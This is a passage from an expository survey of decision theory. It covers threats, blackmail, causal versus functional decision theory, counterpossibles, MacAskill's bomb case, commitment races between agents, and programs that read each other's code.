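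Ordinary fire insurance has the same structure if the customer pays at the end of the year. After a year without a fire, she would have been better off if she had never agreed to pay. If the insurer had no way to enforce payment, paying would be irrational by Gauthier's test, and an insurer who understood this wouldn't cover her.

### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier's solution is to assess policies as well as single intentions. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. On a given occasion, retaliation may cost more than it gains, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation. But the firm should compare its position with what it could have expected without the policy. If it is still better off, retaliating is rational.

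In the deterrence game, a defender with only one threat to make loses 120 if it fails and she carries it out. Without the threat, she would have lost at most 100, so she shouldn't retaliate. Suppose instead that she expects ten encounters, and that a policy of retaliation lowers the chance of attack in each from 50 to 10 per cent. She expects to lose about 120 with the policy and 500 without it. When the one expected attack comes, she can retaliate and still lose far less than she would have expected to lose without the policy.

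The policy must not include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the agent if she had to carry them out. No earlier benefits would outweigh that disaster. She therefore can't sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail and however much she needs it. Gauthier recognises that this leaves some rational agents unable to protect themselves. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will go as well as possible when judged from every point in it.

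The test also applies to targets of blackmail. In the mechanical case, someone who has received the letter should refuse only if her policy prevents about a thousand other demands on her. Schwarz's victim, who would be ruined for refusing to hand over one dollar, should pay.

Parfit's threat-ignorer remains a problem for Gauthier's account. The 1994 test compares the agent's life with the life he would have had without the policy. If ignoring threats once saved his life, he is better off for having adopted the policy even if he now dies over a coconut, because without it he would have died sooner. The account therefore seems to imply that he should refuse, even though the rescue party is already on the beach. Gauthier excludes policies that have failed overall, but that doesn't exclude this one, which has succeeded overall although following it now would kill him.

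### Changing what one wants

Duncan MacIntosh thinks both of Gauthier's theories fail, for a reason like Vorobej's. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, he argues that once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's most advantageous intention is to break his word, because the farmer's aim is the same as before but a different intention now serves it. The neighbour can foresee this as easily as she could foresee ordinary selfishness. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

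MacIntosh also doubts that assurances and threats are as different as Gauthier says. Someone who honours an assurance gives up an advantage too, since the farmer would do better by leaving for Florida. The farmer is still better off than he would have been without the assurance, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is no better off for having made it. But if defenders must avoid threats for that reason, they give up an excellent chance of peace to escape a small chance of a worse war, and MacIntosh doesn't see why expected utility should stop mattering there.

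MacIntosh's main charge is that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a defender could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate, and it would be disastrous for her not to do so. The theory then recommends the brainwashing. But the brainwashing would give her an intention that the theory forbids, and MacIntosh infers that the theory must forbid the brainwashing as well. Lewis's reply applies to this inference, because a rule against having an intention isn't obviously a rule against bringing it about. Kavka held that it could be right to give yourself an intention that no rational person could have.

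MacIntosh's own solution, in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992), is for the defender to change what she wants. At first she wants only to minimise harm. She can best do this by coming to prefer retaliation after an attack by someone whom her readiness to retaliate could have deterred, while still preferring to minimise harm in all other cases. Changing her preferences is best by her old ones because it makes an attack less likely. If an attack comes anyway, retaliating is best by her new ones. She always does what is best by the preferences she has at the time, so she never departs from the ordinary theory of rational choice.

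The new preference has to be for retaliation as an end. If she wanted to retaliate only to reduce harm, she would lose that desire once the attack came. Since she wants retaliation for its own sake, she has no reason to change back, which solves the reversion problem. Because the preference excludes attackers whom nothing could have deterred, she won't take pointless revenge on, for example, someone who had already irrevocably committed to attacking. MacIntosh also answers Lewis's footnote by having the defender change how she ranks all the outcomes, so that retaliating serves her desires as a whole, rather than add a stray desire that conflicts with her others.

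The difficulty is that people can't usually want something just because wanting it would be useful. MacIntosh replies that a fully rational agent would need no drug or hypnotist to change her preferences. They would change automatically, as her beliefs do in response to evidence, and as she comes to want the means to her ends. The comparison with means doesn't quite work, though. A person who wants to catch a train comes to want a taxi because the *taxi* will help her catch it, whereas the defender is supposed to want retaliation because *wanting it* will help her, although retaliating won't. Kavka's toxin puzzle calls into question whether reason alone can produce such a desire.

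Even if it can, the solution depends on judging acts by the agent's present preferences. Parfit's threat-ignorer could come to prefer death to giving up coconuts, but on a theory of self-interest the explosion would still be just as bad for him. MacIntosh argues that theories with a fixed standard of what is good are also inconsistent, because they too recommend producing intentions that they forbid. That argument has the same weakness as his charge against Gauthier.

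### What "rational" applies to

These philosophers agree on which intention would have the best effects, and that carrying it out when the time comes would make things worse by the agent's original preferences. They disagree about which of these facts makes an act rational.

| | Retaliating after a threat fails | Returning the neighbour's help |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Parfit | Irrational | Irrational, if the farmer cares only about himself |
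| Gauthier in 1984 | Rational, if the threat was a good gamble | Rational |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Rational only under a policy that leaves the agent ahead | Rational |
| MacIntosh | Rational, once the agent has come to prefer it | Rational, once the agent has come to prefer it |

Lewis and Parfit assess acquiring a disposition separately from acting on it, so one can be rational and the other irrational. Gauthier first assesses dispositions or ways of deliberating, and holds that an act is rational only because of the deliberation behind it. MacIntosh assesses acts, as Lewis does, but also the preferences by which the agent judges them.

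Gauthier suggested that "rationality" was a technical term in both his work and Parfit's, which would make much of the dispute verbal. Parfit denied this. He was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and Gauthier had claimed that our ordinary ideas were mistaken, which nobody can show by redefining a word. The man with the coconut also still has to decide what to do, whatever we call his options.

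Gauthier's deepest objection to Lewis's view is that under it, a rational person must outwit her own rationality. Parfit doesn't find this troubling. Bad reasoning can also benefit us if somebody rewards it, and we don't conclude that it was good reasoning. Gauthier answers that a belief can be true or false however useful it is, so we can use truth as a standard for judging ways of forming beliefs. He sees no such independent standard for single acts, so he judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's aims over her whole life. Causal decision theorists think that an act's own effects provide such a standard.

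## Rules that choose a policy instead of an act

Causal decision theorists judge acts by their effects, and adopting a rule for later decisions is itself an act. Blackmailers and attackers may respond to the rule an agent follows. An agent who follows CDT can therefore have good reason, by CDT's own standard, to stop following it.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein imagine two copies of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each copy must cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other copy does, a copy gets 1 more by defecting, so copies that follow CDT both defect and get 1 each.

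Suppose the program can rewrite itself before anyone copies it. Under CDT it should become a program that cooperates with its copy, because copying will reproduce the change and each copy will then get 2. But suppose the program misses this chance, and each copy can rewrite itself later. Under CDT each should then leave its code alone, because changing it has no effect on the other copy. The advice differs only because the program's influence has changed. Its preferences are the same at both times, and it knows throughout that the copies will act alike.

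Soares and Fallenstein generalise the result. At any time t, an agent who follows CDT should change itself so that from then on it does whatever would have been best, judged by causal effects as they stood at t. The new rule works well against anyone who starts predicting the agent after t, but it does no better than CDT against a prediction based on how the agent was before t.

The stock-market blackmailer who works from the agent's original code makes a prediction of this second kind, since he asks whether that code would bind itself to refuse. The agent's possible losses are:

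| | The original code would bind itself | The original code would not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds itself | No loss | Loses $150 million |
| Agent does not | No loss | Loses $100 million |

The agent does at least as well in both columns by not binding itself, and better in one, so not binding dominates, just as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. The rule that CDT recommends adopting gives the same answer, even if the agent can adopt it before the researcher steals the code. An agent that expected the original code to reach the same conclusion it does would compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one, and would bind itself.

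Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. That is a natural position for a causal theorist, since an agent can influence a prediction only before the predictor makes it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather call a way of deciding "rational" only if the best theory endorses it, and CDT doesn't endorse itself. But EDT doesn't endorse itself either, and no theory would in a world where somebody punished people for following it.

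### What functional decision theory varies

Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to give the same advice before and after a prediction. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises it as the rule that an agent should choose whichever output of her decision algorithm has the best effects across all the places where that algorithm runs.

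The theory treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. Other systems can compute the same function. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. Both displays depend on what the sum is, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. They count causal dependence as a special case, since a scribe who copies a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. Coincidences don't count. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

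With the notation slightly simplified, the two rules are:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

A is the agent's act, O = x means that she has observed x, and F(x) is her decision procedure's output when she has observed x. The formulas differ in two ways. FDT intervenes on the procedure's output instead of the act, and it uses the observation to select which output to vary, not to rule out possibilities.

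| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent imagines changing | Her act | Her procedure's output, given what she has observed |
| What changes with it | Whatever the act causes | Her act, any copy's act, any accurate prediction, and whatever these cause |
| What stays fixed | Everything else, including the prediction | Everything else, such as a lesion or termites |
| What the blackmail letter does | Rules out cases in which no letter came | Picks out F(letter) as the output to vary |

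In the mechanical blackmail case, an agent who follows FDT and is holding the letter reasons as follows.

1. The blackmailer's prediction depends on F(letter), the output of the agent's procedure on receiving a letter.
2. If F(letter) were "pay", she would expect payment and start the program, and the agent would lose $1,000.
3. If F(letter) were "refuse", she would start the program only by mistake. With an error rate of 0.09 per cent, the agent would lose $900 on average.
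4. The second is better, so F(letter) is "refuse", and the agent refuses.

The agent knows that the letter has come. But the second and third steps compare what would have happened from the start, and no letter comes in nearly all of the possibilities considered in the third step. Schwarz points out that the value FDT assigns to refusing therefore depends mainly on situations in which nobody refuses anything. He thinks it misleading to describe this as asking what would happen if the agent refused, because in ordinary English that question is only about situations in which she refuses. It would be clearer to describe the agent as supposing that FDT recommended refusal.

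The formula varies one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and say that, as far as they know, the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

### Related theories

FDT is close to *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai posted on the online forum LessWrong in 2009. A UDT agent ranks policies using the probabilities she had before observing anything, then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what she has observed. Soares and Fallenstein separate UDT's idea of choosing policies instead of acts from its idea of evaluating a policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it wherever the algorithm runs. An agent who ranked policies by their causal effects would use only the first idea. She would refuse the ordinary blackmailer, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that she would still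 pay the one who works from her original code.

Christopher Meacham proposes in "Binding and its Consequences" (2010) that an agent should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, given her initial beliefs. This proposal resembles the first idea and doesn't require her to suppose anything about mathematical functions. But if she judges bindings by what they cause, it has the same weakness against predictions that began before she existed.

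In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He kept CDT but changed the causal model the agent applies it to. In Spohn's models, the agent's own decision situation, including her beliefs, desires and intentions, appears as a cause of her act. The predictor responds to that same situation, so she can treat the prediction as an effect of her decision. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn and Yudkowsky with independently discovering the second idea in UDT, although Spohn expressed it in causal terms.

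Schwarz thinks the theories closest to FDT are Gauthier's and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares mention neither in the draft he reviewed. On Fisher's view, the right act is one that comes from the disposition it would be best to have. A disposition belongs to a single agent, who could have had a different one. FDT instead supposes different outputs for a function that any number of agents may share, even though the function could not have had any other output.

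### Supposing that a function had a different output

If a function returns "refuse" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 must equal 7,336. To compare her options, an agent who follows FDT must still ask what would happen if the function returned "pay". Philosophers call a conditional whose first part cannot be true a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. The formula assumes that the agent already has a map of what depends on her procedure.

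Schwarz lists three difficulties with supposing that FDT gives a different answer than it does. First, mathematicians often suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction. If agents reason the same way, anything follows from the supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, for example, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Second, an agent who supposes something impossible while remaining sure of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Third, it isn't clear what else to hold fixed. If changing FDT's answer to one problem also changed its answers to others, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of choosing differently in the others.

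The first difficulty affects an existing version of UDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy for which it can prove, in standard arithmetic, that "if the agent's program outputs this policy, this outcome follows". It returns the first policy it finds. In the stock-market case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The copy in the researcher's hands would refuse if the agent did, so the algorithm can prove that refusing leads to losing nothing, and it returns "refuse".

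Suppose the outputs "low", "medium" and "high" are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the program under study always outputs "low". Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "medium". In classical logic, a conditional with a false first part is true, so arithmetic also proves that if the program outputs "medium", the result is worth 3. The algorithm may then return "medium" as the best policy.

This can't happen when the algorithm is choosing its own policy. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and so would choose it. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the algorithm has to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer can always do, and it can't handle problems in which good outcomes are merely likely.

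Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason this way. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. The comparison works well for an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, but it is less helpful once she knows.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. If the winning lottery number was 7, the winning number could still have been even, although 7 itself could not. Similarly, "the agent's decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure she uses, and since she could have used a different one, her procedure could have recommended paying. According to Kocurek, this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death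 in Damascus. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she computes and remains certain while supposing that its output is different. Few people have such knowledge, but a program that can read its own source code might.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea and thought it didn't help. If the agent imagines using another function, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts the new one instead, so the same problem returns. Kocurek's reading seems to avoid this when the predictor has studied the agent herself, because a predictor studying someone with a different procedure would expect something different. It is less clear how the reading applies to two programs that share a procedure by coincidence, because if one had used another procedure, the other presumably would not have changed.

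Kocurek suggests that when agents do need to suppose something impossible, they change what their words mean. An agent's own "not" and "and" may then work in unusual ways, but a theorist describing her in ordinary terms can still give her coherent probabilities, which answers Schwarz's second difficulty. Kocurek, who prefers CDT himself, admits that this isn't a complete theory, because a statement can be reinterpreted in a great many ways and an agent needs to know which are relevant. For example, someone holding a blackmail letter still needs to know which predictions would have been different.

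### Which systems run the same procedure

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about which systems depend on the same function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The foreign calculator could be computing the negative of each answer, or it could be computing the same answer in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers. He thinks nothing about the machines settles which description is right. If so, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's workings, and so does FDT's advice.

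MacAskill objects to saying that a system runs an algorithm whenever its physical states can be matched to the algorithm's steps, because far too many systems would count as running it. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT, and an agent who followed FDT would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

He also argues that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor needs to know only where someone comes from. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion case, and recommend taking both boxes. One can also imagine a series of cases that starts with a lesion and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

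Abram Demski, who defends UDT, suggested to MacAskill that followers of FDT could accept two-boxing against the predictor who uses nationality. MacAskill answered that this would give up much of the reason for preferring FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski also commented on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that other theories have similar problems. EDT, for instance, has trouble when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

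The sudden switch may be avoidable, because dependence can come in degrees. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an opponent who copies the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and argues that a good theory should represent this partial connection. But nobody has a general method for doing so. Soares and Fallenstein say that even perfect copies would be hard to recognise if some were written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also leaves the similarity of algorithms to future work.

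This gap affects the blackmail thresholds. Suppose a blackmailer avoids Scots because they seldom pay. Refusers then get letters less often than payers do, but an Englishman gains no protection by refusing, because the blackmailer never considers how he in particular would respond. Under FDT, the thresholds depend on how often a letter would reach this agent if his procedure recommended refusing, and how often if it recommended paying. One can't infer these rates from the number of letters that payers and refusers receive without also knowing how the blackmailer chooses her targets.

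### The procreation case

Schwarz thinks that the functions FDT varies are shared too widely, and he illustrates this with a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that the man wouldn't exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

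Let h be the value of a happy childless life, m the value of a miserable one with children, and 0 the value of not existing. Let s be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. Under FDT he compares m with (1 − s)h and has children if s is greater than 1 − m/h. If a miserable life is worth 60 per cent as much as a happy one, he has children if s is above 40 per cent. Under CDT he remains childless at any value of s, because his father's choice is in the past.

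A reader objected that no such family could exist. If every generation followed FDT and made the same choice, the first ancestor would have had no reason to accept the misery and so would have had no children. Schwarz answered that he never meant the connection between father and son to be perfect. He added that he couldn't see any meaningful sense, even a statistical one, in which followers of FDT did better here.

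In the procreation case, followers of FDT do better only if one counts people who are never born. Among those who face the choice, the childless are happier. A follower of FDT would say that his procedure made him more likely to exist and face the choice, just as refusing makes a blackmail letter less likely. But someone who avoids a blackmail letter is alive to benefit. The case also shows how FDT differs from choosing the best policy for oneself. The man's own disposition had no influence on his father, so a theory like Fisher's gives him no reason to have children.

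### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample offers a choice between two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor predicted the agent's choice by simulating her. It put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one, and it left a note saying that it had predicted this. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is happy and is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take the left box even though she can see the bomb.

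A reader's comment points out that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, the prediction depended only on what the agent would do if no bomb were visible. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it isn't, so FDT recommends the right box here as well. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The possibilities are then as follows.

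| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would take the left box despite a bomb | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, dies |
| Would take the right box if there were a bomb | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

The agent dies once in 10²⁴ times under the first policy and nearly always loses $100 under the second. The first is better unless she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid this death. If she values avoiding it at $10 million, the first policy is better at any error rate below one in 100,000. The example is therefore much less sensitive to the predictor's accuracy than Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail, in which refusing was the better policy only if the error rate was below one in a million.

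As with the one-dollar letter, a real person who saw the bomb ought to doubt that the predictor had made such a rare mistake. MacAskill rules out this doubt by stipulating that she knows how the boxes were filled, so she is certain that she will die if she takes the left box and lose $100 if she takes the right one. Taking the left box violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, and he considers this more implausible than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

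### Whether to judge the act or the policy

The person with the bomb would be making a terrible choice, but the policy that requires it is almost certain to save her $100. Judged by her initial probabilities, choosing a policy can never do worse on average than choosing each act separately. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses policies can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, so she chooses a different policy only if its average is at least as high. Against predictors, as in the blackmail case, the average can be much higher.

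Demski therefore thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should also explain how agents come to face it. In the bomb case, the explanation is the predictor's procedure, which leaves the left box empty for nearly all agents who would take it. Demski judges policies by how they do across everything that might have happened.

MacAskill objects that this standard would have people ignore what they have learned. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado still seems the better choice. Demski answers that the policies to compare include "choose whichever I turn out to like", which does better than always choosing avocado even by the earlier probabilities. So choosing by policy can differ from ordinary learning only when somebody is predicting what the agent will do with the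 information.

MacAskill's deeper objection is that FDT answers a different question from CDT. He compares decision theory with chess, where checkmate is the standard of success but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. He thinks FDT's defenders mostly argue about which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over a lifetime, and then count an act as right if it follows that procedure. Some moral philosophers similarly hold that an act is right if it follows the best set of rules, even when breaking them would do more good.

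MacAskill doubts that FDT is the best procedure for making decisions, since the best procedure for a human brain consists of rough rules that it can apply, and which rules are best depends on the world. For example, nobody would want their child to follow FDT in a world that burned its followers at the stake. He prefers what he calls global CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules each by their own effects. Under global CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is better to be a cooperative person. This extends the view of Lewis and Parfit, who gave separate verdicts on forming an intention and carrying it out.

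Yudkowsky and Soares resist the separation, arguing that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding takes foresight and often money, whereas an agent who follows FDT gets the same protection without having to post a deposit or destroy a key. MacAskill can accept that being such an agent has this practical advantage, but the advantage doesn't establish that the act is right when the time comes. In the bomb case, an agent who judges acts counts only the $100 she will lose by taking the right box, while one who judges policies also counts the $100 she would have saved if there had been no bomb.

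Designers who follow CDT also build machines that refuse blackmail, so the disagreement has fewer practical consequences than the examples suggest. They would disagree with designers who follow FDT if the blackmailer's model predated the machine's design, or if nobody had committed the machine to refusing before the threat arrived.

### Formal models and an early simulation

Recent work tries to state these theories in a common mathematical language. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use causal graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second variable for the mechanism that determines it. The agent's decision rule then appears in the graph separately from her decision, and a predictor can respond to the rule. One can classify theories by whether the agent considers changes to the decision or to the rule, and by whether she treats a change as an intervention or as evidence. The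 framework represents the disagreement between CDT and FDT but doesn't settle it, because whoever builds the graph still has to draw the links between one agent's rule and another's.

Sjölander adds two variables to the causal model, one for the decision theory an agent follows and one for the agent's beliefs about the situation. This separates the effects of the theory from those of false beliefs, which can make an agent do badly even when it follows the theory perfectly. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and cites Levinstein and Soares's remarks on Newcomb's problem as an example. His own test is to impose a theory on a whole population. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by that test is what he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that does best in a model of what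 would happen to that agent in particular, rather than to people on average. The test compares rules, as defenders of FDT prefer, although personal decision theory itself still ranks acts.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, wrote a program in which agents following FDT compete directly with agents following other theories, and argues that FDT also performs well in classical game theory problems. The program is useful because the programmer has to decide which agents count as running the same procedure and what each can detect about the others, two points that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. An agent's success in such a contest also depends on its opponents.

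## When both sides commit in advance

A policy of refusing protects an agent by influencing whoever predicts it, so it doesn't protect against someone who has already committed to the threat. Suppose the blackmailer in the mechanical case could commit to starting her program against everyone, without looking at how they choose. The table lists her payoff first, in thousands of dollars.

| | She starts it only against payers | She starts it against everyone |
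|---|---|---|
| Target would pay | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Target would refuse | 0, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |

If the target knows that the blackmailer has bound herself, he does best to pay. If she knows that he will refuse whatever happens, she does best to study her targets and leave him alone. Each therefore wants a fixed policy that the other adjusts to. If both fix their policies without knowing the other's, the program runs and each loses a million dollars.

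A blackmailer may have bound herself to threaten a refuser before she knew anything about him, because she expected people like him to pay. He can therefore face a threat even if nobody sensible would bind herself to threaten a known refuser.

### The race to commit

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each can send an army to demand the desert, or hold back and defend its existing borders. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

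| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. As in Slantchev's escalation game, a country that visibly commits first gets its way, here because the other country prefers 0 to −3.

Suppose Aliceland thinks there is a probability s that Bobbesia has already made such a commitment in secret, and that otherwise both would hold back. Committing now is worth −3s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − 5s to Aliceland. Waiting, and holding back, is worth 1 − s. Committing is better whenever s is below 25 per cent, so if both countries' estimates are that low, both commit and they go to war.

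Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences are prone to commitment races. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. Unless they have a reputation to protect, they also give in to credible threats, no matter how those threats came about. CDT agents fit this description.

In such a race, knowledge can be a disadvantage. Aliceland's commitment works only if Bobbesia learns of it, so Bobbesia would be safer if it had made sure it couldn't find out. Each side wants to announce its own commitment without hearing the other's. Kokotajlo adds that an agent yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, regardless of when they are made. An agent that can work out another's commitment just by thinking could therefore lose the race by thinking too much.

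In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent should not simulate the other party before making its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the plan might keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

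An agent that hurries to commit also does so before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve early on to punish bullies, then meet years later and go to war because they define bullying differently. One counts anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution would give them as a bully, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

For example, two parties might be dividing 100 barrels of oil, and one of them can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50 barrels. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the party that could use all 100 gets about 67 and the other about 33. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 117 barrels, and each thinks it is only standing up to a bully.

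Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't settle who should yield. Two exact copies of an FDT agent would both hold back in the desert game, because they would choose alike and a payoff of 1 is better than −3. But a blackmailer and her target are in different positions, so they might act differently even if they follow the same theory. The best policy for each depends on the other's policy. Kokotajlo compares adopting an updateless theory to making many commitments at once, which an agent has a reason to do early, while it still knows little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

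Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. In ordinary life the stakes are usually low enough for reputation to matter more, and people can't bind themselves at will. For example, as a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Software that can rewrite itself might be able to carry out a threat like that.

### Threats, offers and hard bargains

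An agent who wants to refuse threats but accept offers has to tell them apart. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online essay, starts from a *default*, roughly what happens if the other party does nothing. A blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse than the default, while a trader adds one that is better. Without a default for comparison, people could claim to have done you a favour just by not blowing up your car. But once someone has blackmailed you, the default is no longer available, which raises the question of why it should still matter. The essay's hypothesis is that people call a proposal blackmail when they already sense that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, the rule "don't give in to blackmail" leaves the difficult part of the decision to intuition.

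Philosophers have disagreed about the baseline too. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains that Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, yet he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead used a *subtraction baseline*, which compares the proposal with what would happen if the proposer were absent.

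A reader of the online essay suggested asking instead what the other party would have done if they had thought you couldn't respond to incentives. A similar test exists in legal theory. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that a threat of lawful action is coercive only if the action would not have occurred had no threat been possible. A third approach compares the proposal with fair treatment. The three baselines often disagree:

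| Proposal | Without the other party | If they expected no influence | Fair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomber with no other interest in your car wants $1,000 to spare it | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| A vandal who would have enjoyed blowing it up wants $1,000 to spare it | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| A passer-by who would have saved your drowning child anyway wants $1,000 first | Offer | Threat | Threat |
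| A seller will walk away from a profitable sale unless he gets 90 per cent of the gain | Offer | Threat | Threat, if an equal split is fair |

Leaving out the other party is the simplest test, but it counts the passer-by's demand as an offer. The no-influence test gets closer to what makes blackmail worth refusing, because it picks out harm that someone threatens only in the hope of payment. But it gives people a reason to learn to enjoy causing harm, since their threats would then count as offers. Another reader objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't a well-defined agent. Fair treatment requires a standard that both sides accept, but when firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

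The seller's case also shows how a refusal can be a threat. A buyer who rejects 10 per cent of the gain gives up money too, and has no reason to do so except to get better terms. The buyer and seller are therefore both making threats by the no-influence test. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes ordinary negotiation as a series of threats to walk away, and reserves "extortion" for cases where the threatened outcome is worse for the victim than the default. This definition isn't a test of fairness, since one can extort fair treatment.

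The target in the mechanical case is in the same position as the buyer. His policy amounts to telling the blackmailer that they will both lose a million dollars unless she leaves him alone. If her rule is to ignore threats, and she counts his policy as a threat, she will start her program.

An agent choosing a policy can partly avoid the argument about words by asking what she wants others to expect of her. As another reader of the essay put it, you want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick you. This test works well for bombers and shopkeepers but less well for the seller, because a buyer wants sellers to come to her without expecting 90 per cent.

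### Programs that read each other's code

Most proposed remedies let each side make its commitment depend on the other's. CDT can recommend such a commitment, like any other, if the other side will read it before acting.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each, using the earlier payoffs for the two copies. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

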